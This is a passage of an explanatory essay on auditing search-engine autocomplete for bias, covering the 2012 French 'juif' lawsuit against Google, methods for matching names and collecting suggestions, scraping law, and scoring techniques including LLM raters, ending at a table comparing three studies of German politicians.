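In April 2012 SOS Racisme, the Union of Jewish Students of France and two other French anti-racism groups sued Google. Google had been suggesting "juif", the French word for "Jew" or "Jewish", after the names of many public figures. One of them was François Hollande, who was about to win the presidential election. The news site Worldcrunch pointed out that he comes from a Catholic family.

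According to EDRi's *France* (2012), the groups relied on an article of the French penal code that forbids storing, without a person's consent, data that reveals their racial or ethnic origin. The penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. Their case therefore did not depend on "juif" being an insult. They said Google was creating what was probably the largest file on Jews in history, and that its suggestions amplified an image of Jews as running France. They asked the court to forbid Google to store such data or to attach "juif" to people's names.

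French courts had ruled against Google in 2010 and 2011 over suggestions they considered defamatory or insulting, but each of those cases concerned a particular search or name, while this one concerned the same word after many names. Hollande's inclusion also weakened the argument about a "file on Jews", because a list that includes him records what users were curious about and is a poor guide to anyone's origins.

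Google replied that an algorithm had generated the suggestions from the most popular searches and that nobody had chosen them by hand. But its support page, quoted in The Forward's *Google Sued Over 'Jewish or Not?' Searches*, described them as "a reflection of the search activity of all Web users" and also of the web pages that Google had indexed.

The judge appointed a mediator and gave the two sides until 27 June. They settled that month and kept the terms confidential. By then, six groups were involved. Google promised to work with the groups on educational projects about tolerance but did not say whether it would change the feature, according to JTA's *French groups drop suit against Google* (2012). When news of the deal came out, "juif" was still a top suggestion for Hollande, according to The Local's *Google reaches deal over 'Jew' searches*. Kayser-Bril wrote eight years later that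 Google had agreed to remove such suggestions, but the reports from 2012 do not confirm this. Because the two sides settled, the court never ruled on whether repeating a popular search can be discrimination.

The Local says that users of Google's French site often asked whether politicians, actors and other celebrities were Jewish. Search Engine Land's *Google Make Deal With French Anti-Racism Groups Over 'Jew' Search Suggestions* says that French people routinely searched for politicians' names with "juif". Neither gives counts of these searches. The Times of Israel's *Lawsuit dropped as Google reaches deal over 'Jew' searches* infers from the dispute that users were still deeply interested in which prominent people are Jewish, and mentions that Google was still suggesting "juif" for Hollande. But Google's suggestions may have produced some of that interest, since a voter who typed Hollande's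 name to find his tax proposals might have clicked on "juif" out of surprise.

But if the searches really were common and people had typed them in full, there is a good case for leaving the suggestion alone. A search is usually a question, and the people asking this one could include antisemites, Jewish readers, biographers, and anyone who had heard a rumour and wanted to check it. The engine cannot tell them apart, and it counts searches for every name in the same way. If Google removes the word, a company is deciding which questions about public figures are respectable, and EDRi reports that critics already regarded Google's filters as censorship. Removal also hides what Search Engine Land took as a possible sign of strong antisemitism in France, and people who want to fight a prejudice may be better off if they can see it.

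The plaintiffs' objection to the "unsolicited and almost systematic" association holds regardless of who started it. Someone who types only "hollande" hasn't asked about Hollande's religion, but sees "juif" ("Jewish") anyway. The suggestion has no question mark, so a rumour that thousands of people were checking can look like a fact. Repeating the word after the names of politicians, media owners and business leaders also supports the old conspiracy theory that Jews secretly run the country, even if every search was innocent.

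Google could have removed "juif" from its suggestions, because in 2012 it already filtered pornographic, violent and hateful suggestions, along with terms linked to copyright infringement, such as "bittorrent". In every case that AlgorithmWatch reviewed, Google argued that the suggestions were automatic and outside its control, but in most of them the judges noticed that it could remove pornographic ones at will. This doesn't settle whether Google should have removed "juif", because some reasons for hiding pornography don't apply to a question about someone's religion.

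### Bias, treatment and effect

*Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), an early and influential paper by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, calls a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. This definition excludes occasional errors and consistent differences that wrong nobody. Haak and Schaer define bias more broadly, as any systematic difference in topics between groups. If "budget" followed men's names more often than women's, they would call that bias even if it put nobody at an unfair disadvantage.

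Friedman and Nissenbaum also describe three sources of bias. Bias can exist in society before anyone builds the system, result from technical limits, or emerge later as people use the system in new circumstances. A system that accurately copies its users' prejudices can therefore still be biased. Google's reply about popular searches explains where the association came from, but doesn't settle whether showing it was unfair.

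Lawyers and social scientists often distinguish different treatment from unequal effect. An engine that adds "husband" to a new councillor's name because the name is a woman's treats her differently. An engine has an unequal effect if it counts searches for every name by the same rule and suggests "husband" after women's names because users search for it. Google did not discriminate by counting searches for "juif" accurately if discrimination means only different treatment. It may have discriminated if the term also covers unequal effect, depending on whether the suggestion was useful enough to justify the harm.

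In *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), Safiya Umoja Noble, an American scholar of information, argues that if the majority decides what a search engine shows, a minority has little power over how it appears there. Her best-known example is a Google search for "black girls" that returned pornography. Her argument is plainly true of a system that counts queries. Jewish users in France, for example, were too few to push "juif" off the list by searching for other things.

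Kayser-Bril cites the same book for the claim that search results and suggestions shape social values as much as they reflect them. This claim is harder to establish, and Epstein's experiment on votes does not establish it, because participants were persuaded mostly by one-sided web pages and their opinions were about two politicians, not an ethnic group.

An auditor who compared suggestions for Jewish and non-Jewish politicians could easily have missed the problem with "juif". The two groups' lists might have been similar, since the word also appeared after Hollande's name. Comparing how often "juif", "catholique" and "protestant" appeared after the same names would have revealed more. If users asked about all three religions equally often and Google showed only "juif", the engine was treating the religions differently, but if users asked only whether politicians were Jewish, the difference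 began with the users.

Testing for different treatment is easier when the auditor can change a name and nothing else. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes an experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered American job advertisements with pairs of fictitious CVs that were identical except for the name. CVs with white-sounding names such as Emily and Greg were 50% more likely to get a callback than those with Black-sounding names such as Lakisha and Jamal. Critics have asked whether employers were reacting to race or to how familiar the names were. Search engine audits have a further problem, because replacing one real person's name with another's also changes the searches, clicks and news stories associated with it.

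## Choosing the names and collecting the suggestions

An invented name has no past searches or news stories to confuse a comparison, but it often has no suggestions either. If nobody has ever looked up "Lakisha Brandvold", the search engine may show nothing, or show suggestions for someone with a similar name. An auditor who gets empty lists for both "Lakisha Brandvold" and "Emily Brandvold" learns nothing about names that people do search for. Joining a common first name to a common surname produces more suggestions, but real people then share the name. The list for "Emily Baker" mixes suggestions about the different Emily Bakers people look up.

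Search engines offer plenty of suggestions for real public figures, and an auditor can look up their sex, age and job instead of guessing from their names. Bonart, Samokhina and colleagues used the names of 629 members of the German parliament in *An Investigation of Biases in Web Search Engine Query Suggestions* (2019). Haak and Schaer later expanded the same collection to 3,047 search terms and found the sex, age, party and home state of 1,227 people, partly from public databases such as Wikidata.

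They then dropped every search term whose suggestions contained fewer than ten usable words, which left 2,510 terms. The cutoff is sensible because a percentage based on three words means little, but it removes the least known people. If more women than men fall below the limit, the auditor will be comparing unusually prominent women with less prominent men.

The bigger difficulty with real people is that no two have had the same career. An auditor can reduce this difficulty by matching people carefully. With invented names, the auditor's effort goes into checking what readers infer from each name.

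### What a name signals

A German reader can usually tell that Anna is a woman and Stefan a man, but ethnicity is harder to infer from a name. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) reports that only 18.9% of Black children born in New York state between 1994 and 2012 received a name that Black mothers chose more often than white mothers. Of the 15 names that Black mothers used more than 3,000 times each, only Isaiah was more common among Black mothers than white mothers. The other 14 were names like Ashley and Joshua. Even the most distinctive names are not exclusive to Black mothers. Gaddis reports that 80% of children called Jamal and 84% of those called Latoya had Black mothers.

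An audit that uses only distinctively Black names therefore leaves out the names most Black people have. It may still be the right choice, because a name has to be recognisable as Black before anyone can react to it as such.

Birth records show who has a name but not what other people assume from it, so researchers also run surveys. In *Biases in COVID-19 Medical Resource Dilemmas*, 100 Americans guessed whether each of 31 names belonged to a Black, Latino or white man or woman before the experiment began. The researchers used 24 of the names, four for each of the six groups, and at least 80% of the participants had guessed each of these correctly.

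An 80% pass mark still leaves room for error. Suppose that some kind of suggestion would be 10 percentage points more common for names that everyone reads as Black than for names that everyone reads as white. If one user in five mistakes each name for one from the other group, and the suggestions follow what users believe, the auditor will measure a smaller gap:

measured gap = 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points

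Choosing the most recognisable names reduces this error but makes another worse. Gaddis found that people were less likely to see Jalen and Nia as Black names than DaShawn and Tanisha. Highly educated Black mothers more often choose names like the first two, and less educated Black mothers names like the last two. An auditor who keeps only the Black names that nearly everyone recognises will tend to keep those associated with less education, and may then mistake a difference caused by social class for one caused by race.

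Researchers disagree about how much the social class associated with a name matters. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) found little evidence that employers in its CV experiment inferred social class from the names. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) drew on five studies, with samples of between 1,004 and 5,631, and found that names did carry information about class. Both findings could be right, because people may associate a name with poverty when asked to in a survey but pay little attention to that association when they read a CV. Nobody knows which of these is closer to how people behave when they look someone up.

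The safest approach is to compare names that people associate with the same social class. *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023) provides tested names for this purpose, with data on the race people assume from each name and on other assumed attributes such as income, education and citizenship. People associate DaShawn with little education and Jalen with more, so an auditor could pair each with a white-sounding name that people associate with the same level of education. If the same gap appeared in both pairs, class would be a poor explanation for it.

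Names also indicate age. The names in the Emily and Greg experiment came from Massachusetts birth certificates of 1974 to 1979, so people given them then are now about 50. Gaddis used names from births in the early 2000s. If an auditor took the Black-sounding names from one list and the white-sounding names from the other, the two groups would differ in age by a generation. Haak and Schaer found that suggestions do vary with age, at least for German politicians, with younger ones getting more personal suggestions.

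Rarity is the hardest of these problems to remove, because distinctive names are often uncommon. Suppose there are 2,000 Emily Bakers and 20 Lakisha Bakers, and one person in each group made the news for being arrested. Searches about the arrested Emily are mixed in with searches for many other Emily Bakers, while searches about the arrested Lakisha may make up most of the searches for her name. The engine might then suggest "arrested" only for Lakisha Baker. The arrest rate in this example is a hundred times higher among the Lakisha Bakers, but only because there are so few of them. Comparing Lakisha Baker with an equally rare white-sounding name would be fairer.

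### The two Gerd Müllers

Haak and Schaer dropped the former minister Gerd Müller because he shares his name with a footballer. This removed 610 different suggestions, which was twice as many as the average name produced and 7% of the collection at that stage. If they had kept the name, those suggestions would have counted as evidence about how Google presents male politicians.

They noticed because the footballer is so famous. It would be harder to notice that a local politician shares a name with a dentist and a minor actor, since the list might contain three suggestions about each of them. Words like "age" and "wife" could refer to any of them.

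Adding a word to the name can separate two people who share it, but it also changes the suggestions for the person of interest. The search "gerd müller minister" would remove most suggestions about the footballer, but also most of those about the minister's private life. Haak and Schaer's list of search terms included "Volker Beck (Köln)", which identifies a politician by adding the city of Cologne. Few users would type a name like that, so its suggestions may be a poor guide to what people see when they look for Beck.

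Dropping the name is cleaner, though it can bias the sample if namesakes are more common in one group. Most of the footballers famous enough to displace a politician's search suggestions are men, so this rule will probably remove more male politicians than female ones. The auditor should report how many names the rule removed from each group.

### Matching one pair

Anna Keller, the invented politician from the earlier examples, was born in 1975 and sits on her parliament's finance committee. An auditor wants to compare her with a man. Before looking at anyone's suggestions, the auditor decides that he must belong to the same party and committee, have been born within five years of her, and be within 20% of her in both news coverage and estimated searches. Four men from her party come close:

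| Name | Born | Position | News articles last year | Searches a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Keller | 1975 | Finance committee | 600 | 9,000 |
| Stefan Roth | 1973 | Finance committee | 550 | 8,500 |
| Peter Lang | 1971 | Finance minister | 12,000 | 200,000 |
| Jan Vogel | 1991 | Finance committee | 580 | 9,200 |
| Thomas Müller | 1976 | Finance committee | unclear | unclear |

The auditor can match Keller only with Roth. Lang is far better known than Keller, and Vogel is 16 years younger. Müller would otherwise be suitable, but he shares his name with a well-known footballer, so the auditor can't tell how many of the articles and searches are about the footballer.

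The auditor then searches for "anna keller" and "stefan roth" and reads the first page of results for each. Nine of the ten links for Keller and eight of the ten for Roth are about the politicians, so both names pass.

Another difference is that about 200 of the articles on Keller discuss her divorce, while none of those on Roth mention his marriage. As with matching ministers by department, the auditor could look for a man whose divorce also made the news if the question is only what Google does. Otherwise the auditor should record the difference and keep the pair, since newspapers may have covered Keller's divorce so heavily because she is a woman.

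Keller and Roth stay paired whatever their suggestions turn out to be. If the auditor could replace Roth after seeing his suggestions, they could easily create or remove a gap without meaning to. A single pair can't show much, because any difference could come from something peculiar to Keller or Roth. With a hundred pairs, such peculiarities should mostly cancel out.

### Direct requests and real browsers

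While someone types, the browser sends the unfinished text to the search engine, which returns a list of suggestions. Bonart and colleagues used a program to send the same kind of request, without a browser, to Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo twice a day. It typically got back between four and ten suggestions, and it recorded the position of each one and the time. On 3 August 2017, DuckDuckGo's list for Angela Merkel began with "biography", "husband" and "young", and "eye roll" came sixth.

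Direct requests take little effort. Those that Haak and Schaer used contained only the search term, a language and a location, so nobody's search history could influence the suggestions. This makes the suggestions less realistic, since Google says that it takes users' past searches into account. Google's redesigned search box may also show AI-powered suggestions that a direct request does not return, and an auditor would have to open a browser to check.

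Even in a clean request, the language and location settings matter. Bonart and colleagues used German for Google and Bing but English for DuckDuckGo. Only 85 of the 10,357 suggestions appeared in all three engines, probably partly because of the difference in language. Suggestions also vary with location, so every request for Keller and Roth should use the same one, preferably somewhere that neither of them represents.

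For *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018) recruited 187 Americans just after Donald Trump's first inauguration to find out what real people see. Each installed a browser extension that ran 21 searches, including "Donald Trump" and "Mike Pence", and then searched for the four suggestions Google offered for each. The extension ran every search in a normal and a private window at the same time. Both windows were on the same computer in the same place, so differences between their results probably came from the cookies that the private window withheld.

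The differences in web results were fairly small. On average they were 19.3% larger for people who had logged in to a Google account than for people who had not. Robertson and colleagues compared search suggestions only between participants, not between the two windows. For "2017 US President" everyone got the same four suggestions, while "China" produced 69 different ones across the group. Personal history could explain some of that variety, but so could the participants' locations or the news over the five weeks of the study.

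An audit of names could apply the same design to the suggestions. Volunteers would type "anna keller" and "stefan roth" in both a normal and a private browser window. If Keller's list were more personal than Roth's even in the private windows, the volunteers' own histories could not be the main cause. If the gap appeared only in the normal windows, the auditor would want to know what those volunteers had searched for.

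When an auditor works in a browser, one search can affect the next. Robertson and colleagues note that earlier audits found this effect, with a search for "Hillary Clinton" changing the results for "email". An auditor who always enters the woman's name first could mistake this effect for a difference between the sexes. Putting the names in random order and pausing between searches should help.

Collecting suggestions can also change them. The extension submitted real searches, which hardly matters for a name like Donald Trump's, but searches by 187 volunteers could easily change the suggestions for a name that few people look up. For such names, reading the suggestions without submitting a search is safer.

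### From ten suggestions to 270

Ten suggestions per name provide very little data, especially when several, such as "age" and "twitter", appear for everybody. In 2019 Robertson, Shan Jiang, Lazer and Christo Wilson presented a way to collect more, called recursive algorithm interrogation. A program enters a query and records the suggestions, then repeats the process with each suggestion as a new query. The result is a tree with the original query at its root.

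The software for this, *suggests*, is free on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its publisher, gitronald, gives an example that starts with "abortion" and goes four levels deep. The first suggestions include "abortion laws 2019", "abortion pill" and "abortion movie". Less than 14 minutes later the program was entering "cast of unplanned wedding", apparently because an anti-abortion film is called *Unplanned*. The program waits about a second between requests because search engines block programs that go faster.

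Haak and Schaer added a step that makes the tree much wider at the start. Besides the name alone, their program entered the name followed by each letter of the alphabet. For Anna Keller it would enter "anna keller", then "anna keller a", which might bring up "age", "address" and "abitur" (the German school-leaving exam), then "anna keller b", and so on to "anna keller z". Each of these 27 queries can return ten suggestions:

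10 + 26 × 10 = 270

The real number is lower, because "age" will probably appear both for the name alone and under "a", and because few people search for anything about Keller that begins with "x".

The program then enters each of these suggestions in turn. If every one led to ten new suggestions, there would be 2,700 on the second level and 2.7 billion on the eighth. Haak and Schaer went eight levels deep with 55 names and collected 21,407 suggestions, so most branches evidently ended early or repeated what the program had already found. Removing the politicians' names from the suggestions left 8,899 different ones.

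Some branches lead away from the person. For example, one of the suggestions for Volker Wissing, the German transport minister at the time, was just "wissing", which is also the name of a town. Every suggestion that followed from it was about the town. Haak and Schaer therefore cut off any branch that began with a suggestion not containing the politician's name, allowing for misspellings and different ways of writing letters such as "ü". This removed 210 suggestions, about 2% of the total.

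The same thing could happen to Stefan Roth, since Roth is a town in Bavaria. In Keller's tree, a program that looked only for the letters "anna keller" would also keep "anna kellermann" and everything about Kellermann that followed. The program should look for whole words instead. Even then, it might remove something useful. If a suggestion for "anna keller" were "finance committee divorce", the program would remove it because it doesn't contain her name, even though it is about her.

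Collecting more suggestions does not necessarily give a better picture of what people see. Anyone who types "anna keller" sees the top ten, but only someone who then types "q" sees the suggestions under "q", which may come from a handful of searches. A simple count still gives each of these as much weight as "husband". Haak and Schaer found opposite gender gaps in their two studies, and say that the suggestions collected by adding letters may be part of the reason. It is worth recording how the program reached each suggestion, so that the auditor can analyse the first ten separately from the rest.

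The tree does have an advantage for studying people who already have a question in mind. A voter who wants to know about Keller's budget proposals will type "b" after Keller's name, and the auditor can see whether Google then suggests "budget" or "boyfriend".

### How quickly the lists change

Haak and Schaer collected their tree over two days in February 2022, so a minister in the news that week would have had unusual suggestions. The alternative is to collect only the top ten suggestions, but repeatedly.

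Comparing two lists from different days requires a measure that gives more weight to the top. Bonart and colleagues used one called rank-biased overlap (RBO). It compares the first suggestion on each list, then the first two, then the first three, and so on, and takes a weighted average of how much they have in common:

RBO = (1 − *p*) Σ *p*^(*d*−1) × *A_d*

Here *A_d* is the share of the top *d* suggestions that appear on both lists, and the sum runs over every depth *d*. The number *p*, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the weights fall, and when *p* is close to 0, only the first suggestion matters. Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0.

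Bonart and colleagues set *p* at 0.9. Suppose Keller's list has ten suggestions and only the last one changes tomorrow. If the calculation stops at ten places and is rescaled so that identical lists still score 1, the score is 0.99. If only the first one changes, the score is 0.64.

In their Google data, each politician's list was almost the same as the one before it, with an average RBO score of 0.98. The lists moved away from the first one quickly for a few months and then more slowly. After a year, their average score against the first list was about 0.45. The researchers interpret this to mean that the lists still shared around 45% of their suggestions, but RBO is not a simple percentage. As the example shows, lists that share nine of their ten suggestions can score 0.64.

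If the lists had lost 2% of their overlap at every collection and never regained it, the overlap would have fallen to about 0.3 within a month, or 60 collections (0.98^60 ≈ 0.3). It was still 0.45 after a year, so some suggestions probably hardly ever left the lists, and others left and came back. Bonart and colleagues found both lasting and brief suggestions, and thought that the brief ones often came from the news. Suggestions for well-known politicians such as Merkel seemed to vary more over time than those for obscure ones.

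The auditor should therefore collect the lists for Keller and Roth at the same time. If Keller's list dates from March and Roth's from the following March, ordinary change over the year could explain a difference between them. Collecting both lists on several days over a few months would also show whether a difference lasts longer than a news story.

Collecting suggestions twice a day may strengthen a study less than the number of lists implies. Over the 34 months of Haak and Schaer's collection, a program running twice a day would gather more than 2,000 lists for each name on each search engine. But a list that is nearly a copy of the previous one adds almost no information. An auditor who wants to know whether women and men get different suggestions would usually learn more by adding another hundred names than by collecting for another hundred days.

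### Access in late 2026

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal way to request data that no outside test can reveal. They can apply to a national regulator for approval, and the regulator can then require a very large search engine to provide internal data for research into systemic risks in the EU. Google Search is one of these engines, and the Act's systemic risks include harm to the right to non-discrimination. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests and show that they can protect the data. Google can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets.

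An auditor could use this route to request, for each name, the number of searches that users typed in full and the number they picked from the suggestions. Those two counts would help more in identifying a feedback loop than years of collecting lists. The same article also entitles qualifying researchers to data already public on the search engine's pages, which could arguably include the suggestions.

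Without such access, auditors depend on automated collection, often called scraping. In December 2025 Google sued SerpApi, a company that scrapes Google's search results for paying customers. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, explains that Google relied on an American law against breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works. The lock is SearchGuard, which sends unfamiliar visitors a small piece of code to run. An ordinary browser runs it without the user noticing, but programs that send huge numbers of queries usually can't.

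A judge dismissed the case in July 2026 but allowed Google to try again. The judge reasoned that many results pages contain nothing under copyright, and that Google had not claimed that the owners of any copyrighted material had authorised it to use SearchGuard on their behalf. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms* that Google added details of its licences in August. The judge dismissed that version too. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that Google had until 30 November to file another.

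The judge ruled only on whether Google had made out a claim under this particular law and, as Schwartz points out, did not declare scraping lawful. The same claim would probably be weaker against someone who collected only suggestions, because a list of suggestions such as "age" and "husband" contains even less copyrightable material than a results page. Google could still object on other grounds, such as its terms of service, and it can block a program without going to court.

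A program may also get the wrong answer without being blocked. Nozzle's *Google Plays Dumb*, from October 2026, analysed 248 million results pages collected by rank trackers, which are programs that check where websites appear in search results. From 16 September, 13.9% of the pages ignored part of the query, up from 0.06% before, and the share peaked at 39.9% on 28 September. One search for "easy strawberry jam" returned a recipe at the top, but the links underneath were about the television series *Easy* and other things called "easy".

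Nozzle, which sells this kind of data, regards the faults as Google's way of dealing with rank trackers. Its figures cover results pages, so they do not show that Google sends programs false Autocomplete suggestions. They are a more direct warning for anyone who collects related searches, because the "People also search for" section on these pages matched the one remaining word. A program that searched for "anna keller" could record related searches for "anna" without any sign of an error, since the page title almost always still showed the full query.

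A few volunteers could catch most such faults by typing a random sample of the names by hand in a private window, on the same day and in the same place as the program. If their lists for Keller and Roth closely match the program's, the collection is probably sound. If not, collecting again may be enough, because Nozzle found that the next page was normal 86% of the time. The auditor should also check whether the faults affect women's and men's names equally. A name like "Anna-Lena Keller-Schmidt" gives a search engine more words to ignore than "Stefan Roth", so if more women than men in the sample had double names, faulty pages could produce a gap that ordinary users would not see.

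## Scoring the suggestions and testing for group differences

"Husband" after Anna Keller's name is plainly a personal completion and "tax plan" a political one, but many completions are harder to sort. *On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation* (Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues, 2020) discusses "prince william trash". People who type it probably want to know about rubbish collection in Prince William County, Virginia, but it looks like an insult to the heir to the British throne. Similarly, "judd apatow sick in the head" is a search for a book by the film director.

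A normally harmless word can also be an insult after a particular name. "Man" would mean very little after Stefan Roth's name, but after a woman's name it could be a taunt about her sex. Hazen and colleagues call this mislabelling, and say that ordinary filters miss it because the word itself is harmless. Conversely, "serial killer" is defamatory after most names but accurate after a few.

### Human raters

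People can catch such cases, so an auditor might ask two raters to read every completion and compare their answers. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each mark 10 of 100 completions as insulting, with only five in common. They agree on 90 of the 100, including 85 that neither marked. Two raters who each marked 10 at random would agree on about 82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

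Deciding whether to show raters the name is difficult. In experiments for *When Are Search Completion Suggestions Problematic?*, Olteanu, Diaz and Kazai (2020) varied the typed text, the searcher's possible purpose and the list of suggestions. Participants objected to some suggestions regardless of the typed text, and to others only after particular text. Raters who see "man" or "trash" without the name will miss problems of the second kind. But raters who see the name may apply their own stereotypes, for example by reading "legs" as sexual interest after a woman's name and as a question about an injury after a man's.

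One group of raters could score the completions with the names visible and another with the names hidden. If women's completions score worse only when the names are visible, the words themselves are no worse. The auditor then has to read the completions to find out whether they mean something different beside a woman's name or the raters just assumed that they do.

### Word lists and word vectors

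Reading thousands of suggestions takes a long time, and researchers have mostly left the sorting to software. Pradel (2021), in *Biased Political Information in Search Engines and Their Effects*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Cologne, used lists of words. Words about family, friends, leisure, the body and sex counted as personal, along with some that Pradel added by hand, such as "tattoo". Words about work, parties, organisations and political events counted as part of the politician's role. The score for each politician compares the two counts:

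score = log((personal words + 0.5) / (role words + 0.5))

A score of 0 means equal numbers of personal and role words, and a negative score means more role words. Adding 0.5 to each count prevents division by zero. If Keller's suggestions contain three personal words and five role words, her score is log(3.5/5.5) = −0.45.

Anyone can check a word list, but the list doesn't account for context. For example, "children" is on Pradel's family list, but after the name of a minister for family affairs, it may well refer to policy.

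Bonart and colleagues derived the topics from the data instead. They used a program that had processed more than 600 million words of German news and Wikipedia text and turned each word into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Words that appear in similar surroundings get similar vectors, so "wife" is near "brother". They then sorted the vectors into groups with a method called k-means, which places a few centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

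Statistical checks favoured three groups of words, which the researchers read and then named politics and economics, personal and emotional topics, and places. Every word had to be assigned to a group, so the personal group contained "airplane" and "simple" as well as "pregnant" and "wife".

Phrases are harder to group. Bonart and colleagues left them out and merged different forms of a word, which helped reduce their 10,357 different suggestions to the 3,040 single words they grouped. Haak and Schaer, who studied 55 names, kept the phrases and gave each one the average of its words' vectors. This put "election berlin" and "lennestadt passed away" among the places, although the first is about politics and the second about a death. It also put "freedom day", a slogan for the end of Covid restrictions, in the personal group.

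Such mistakes make a gap look smaller if they affect women and men equally, but they can create a false one if they don't. German has separate words for a male minister (*Minister*) and a female one (*Ministerin*), and word vectors are known to pick up gender stereotypes from the text they are trained on. If *Ministerin* were closer to the family words than *Minister*, the software would count the same job as personal for women and political for men. Checking that both forms fall in the same group takes a minute.

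### Language models comparing pairs

A language model can read a whole phrase. In *Investigating Bias in Political Search Query Suggestions by Relative Comparison with LLMs*, Haak, Engelmann and colleagues (2024) gave a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 about 9,000 suggestions for 20 American political topics, such as "democrats". They asked it whether a suggestion had a political slant, could offend someone, or was fit for a child to read. The study used "bias" to mean something closer to hostility or harm than to a difference between groups.

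Asked for a score from 0 to 100, the model gave 81% of the suggestions 0 or close to it and used only a handful of values for the rest. That was good enough to separate biased suggestions from unbiased ones but useless for ranking them. So the researchers took the 1,729 suggestions that scored above 10, showed them to the model in pairs and asked which was the more biased. They turned the answers into ratings with the Elo system, which comes from chess:

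expected result for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

new rating of A = old rating + 16 × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 if the model picks A and 0 if it picks B. Every suggestion starts at 1200, so the winner of a first comparison rises to 1208 and the loser falls to 1192. A suggestion rated 1400 that beats one rated 1200 gains only about 4 points, because its higher rating made a win likely. If it loses, the lower-rated suggestion gains about 12. Eight rounds took 6,916 comparisons. "Feminism ruined movies" ranked near the top and "abortion california" near the bottom.

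An Elo rating rates a suggestion only relative to the others in its pool. An auditor who rated women's suggestions in one pool and men's in another would get the same average for both, however different the suggestions were, so the suggestions for all the names have to be rated in one pool.

It is less clear how far to trust the model. Haak and colleagues report a kappa of 0.66 between human and GPT rankings, which is decent agreement, but the task was to judge how simple a text is rather than how biased. They looked through the bias rankings themselves and mostly agreed with them.

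Language models used as raters also appear to have a gender bias of their own, according to the project poster *Untersuchung von geschlechtsspezifischen Verzerrungen in automatisierten Systemen zur Bewertung von Online-Suchen* (Haak, 2026). One of the project's questions is whether the models judge "legs" differently after a woman's name and a man's. If they do, identical suggestions for Keller and Roth would get different ratings. The auditor can test for this by giving the model every completion with both names, such as "anna keller legs" and "stefan roth legs". Human raters might well make the same distinction, and they wouldn't necessarily be wrong.

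### Counting the top of the list for more

Once each completion has a topic, the simplest score is the topic's share of the list. But hardly anyone looks at the tenth suggestion. In their study of 34 months of suggestions, Haak and Schaer therefore used discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a formula that researchers normally use to judge search results:

DCG = Σ (2^*P* − 1) / log₂(*i* + 1)

The sum runs over the ten places on the list. *P*, which lies between 0 and 1, is the topic's share of the suggestions at place *i* over the whole period.

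If Keller's first suggestion is always political and her others never are, her political score is (2¹ − 1)/log₂2 = 1. If only her third suggestion is political, her score is (2¹ − 1)/log₂4 = 0.5. A tenth suggestion that is always political adds 0.29, and if all ten suggestions are always political, the score is 4.54.

Because of the weights, a person with fewer political suggestions can get a higher score. Suppose Keller has political suggestions in eighth, ninth and tenth place, and Roth has only one, in first. Keller's score is 0.32 + 0.30 + 0.29 = 0.91, and Roth's is 1.

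Because *P* is an exponent, DCG gives a lower score to a topic that moves around the list than to one that stays in one place. If "budget" spends half the period in first place and half in second, its score is 0.41 + 0.26 = 0.68, which is lower than the average of the two places' weights, 0.82. If one group's suggestions changed position more often, perhaps because its members were in the news more, its scores would tend to be lower for that reason alone. Replacing 2^*P* − 1 with plain *P* would remove the problem.

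DCG's weights also fall more slowly down the list than people's attention does. In the eye-tracking experiment, people looked at the first suggestion about 23 times as long as at the last, but DCG gives the first suggestion only three and a half times the weight of the tenth. An auditor who wants to know what people notice could try steeper weights and check whether the gap remains.

### The regression

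A regression estimates how much each attribute of a person adds to or subtracts from a score while holding the other attributes in the model constant. For personal suggestions, the model of Bonart and colleagues looks like this:

personal share = β₀ + β₁ × male + β₂ × age + (terms for party and home state) + error

"Male" is 1 for men and 0 for women. Party and state are coded the same way, with the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), a centre-right party, and the state of Baden-Württemberg as the references. The model uses the values of β that fit the data best. For a 40-year-old woman in the reference party and state, it predicts 0.353 − 0.002 × 40 = 0.273, or about 27% personal suggestions. The value of β₁ was −0.024, so the prediction for an otherwise identical man is about 25%.

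The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if sex made no difference, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when *p* is below 0.05. R² is the share of the variation between politicians that the model explains. Here it was about 0.06 after a standard adjustment for the number of attributes, so sex, age, party and state together were poor predictors of any one politician's suggestions. A low R² doesn't rule out a real difference between the averages, but it means that the two groups overlap heavily.

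The regression did not control for fame or office, so if the women in parliament were more often backbenchers than the men, β₁ would include the effect of that difference.

With matched pairs like Keller and Roth, the auditor doesn't need a regression. They take the difference in score within each pair and average it over all pairs. Then they flip a coin for each pair, swap the two labels if it comes up heads, and recalculate the average. After 10,000 rounds, the p-value is the share of rounds whose average is at least as far from zero as the original average.

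### Three studies of German politicians

Researchers at TH Köln, a university in Cologne, have tested German politicians' names three times. Bonart and colleagues published their study in December 2019. Haak and Schaer presented the 34-month study in April 2021 and the study of 55 names in June 2022. They posted copies of both online only in January 2026, which makes the 34-month study look newer than it is.

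| | 2019 study | 2021 study | 2022 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 629 | 1,227 | 55, later 54 |
| Period | Feb–June 2017 | 34 months from 2017 | two days in Feb 2022 |
| Search engines | Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo | the same three | Google |
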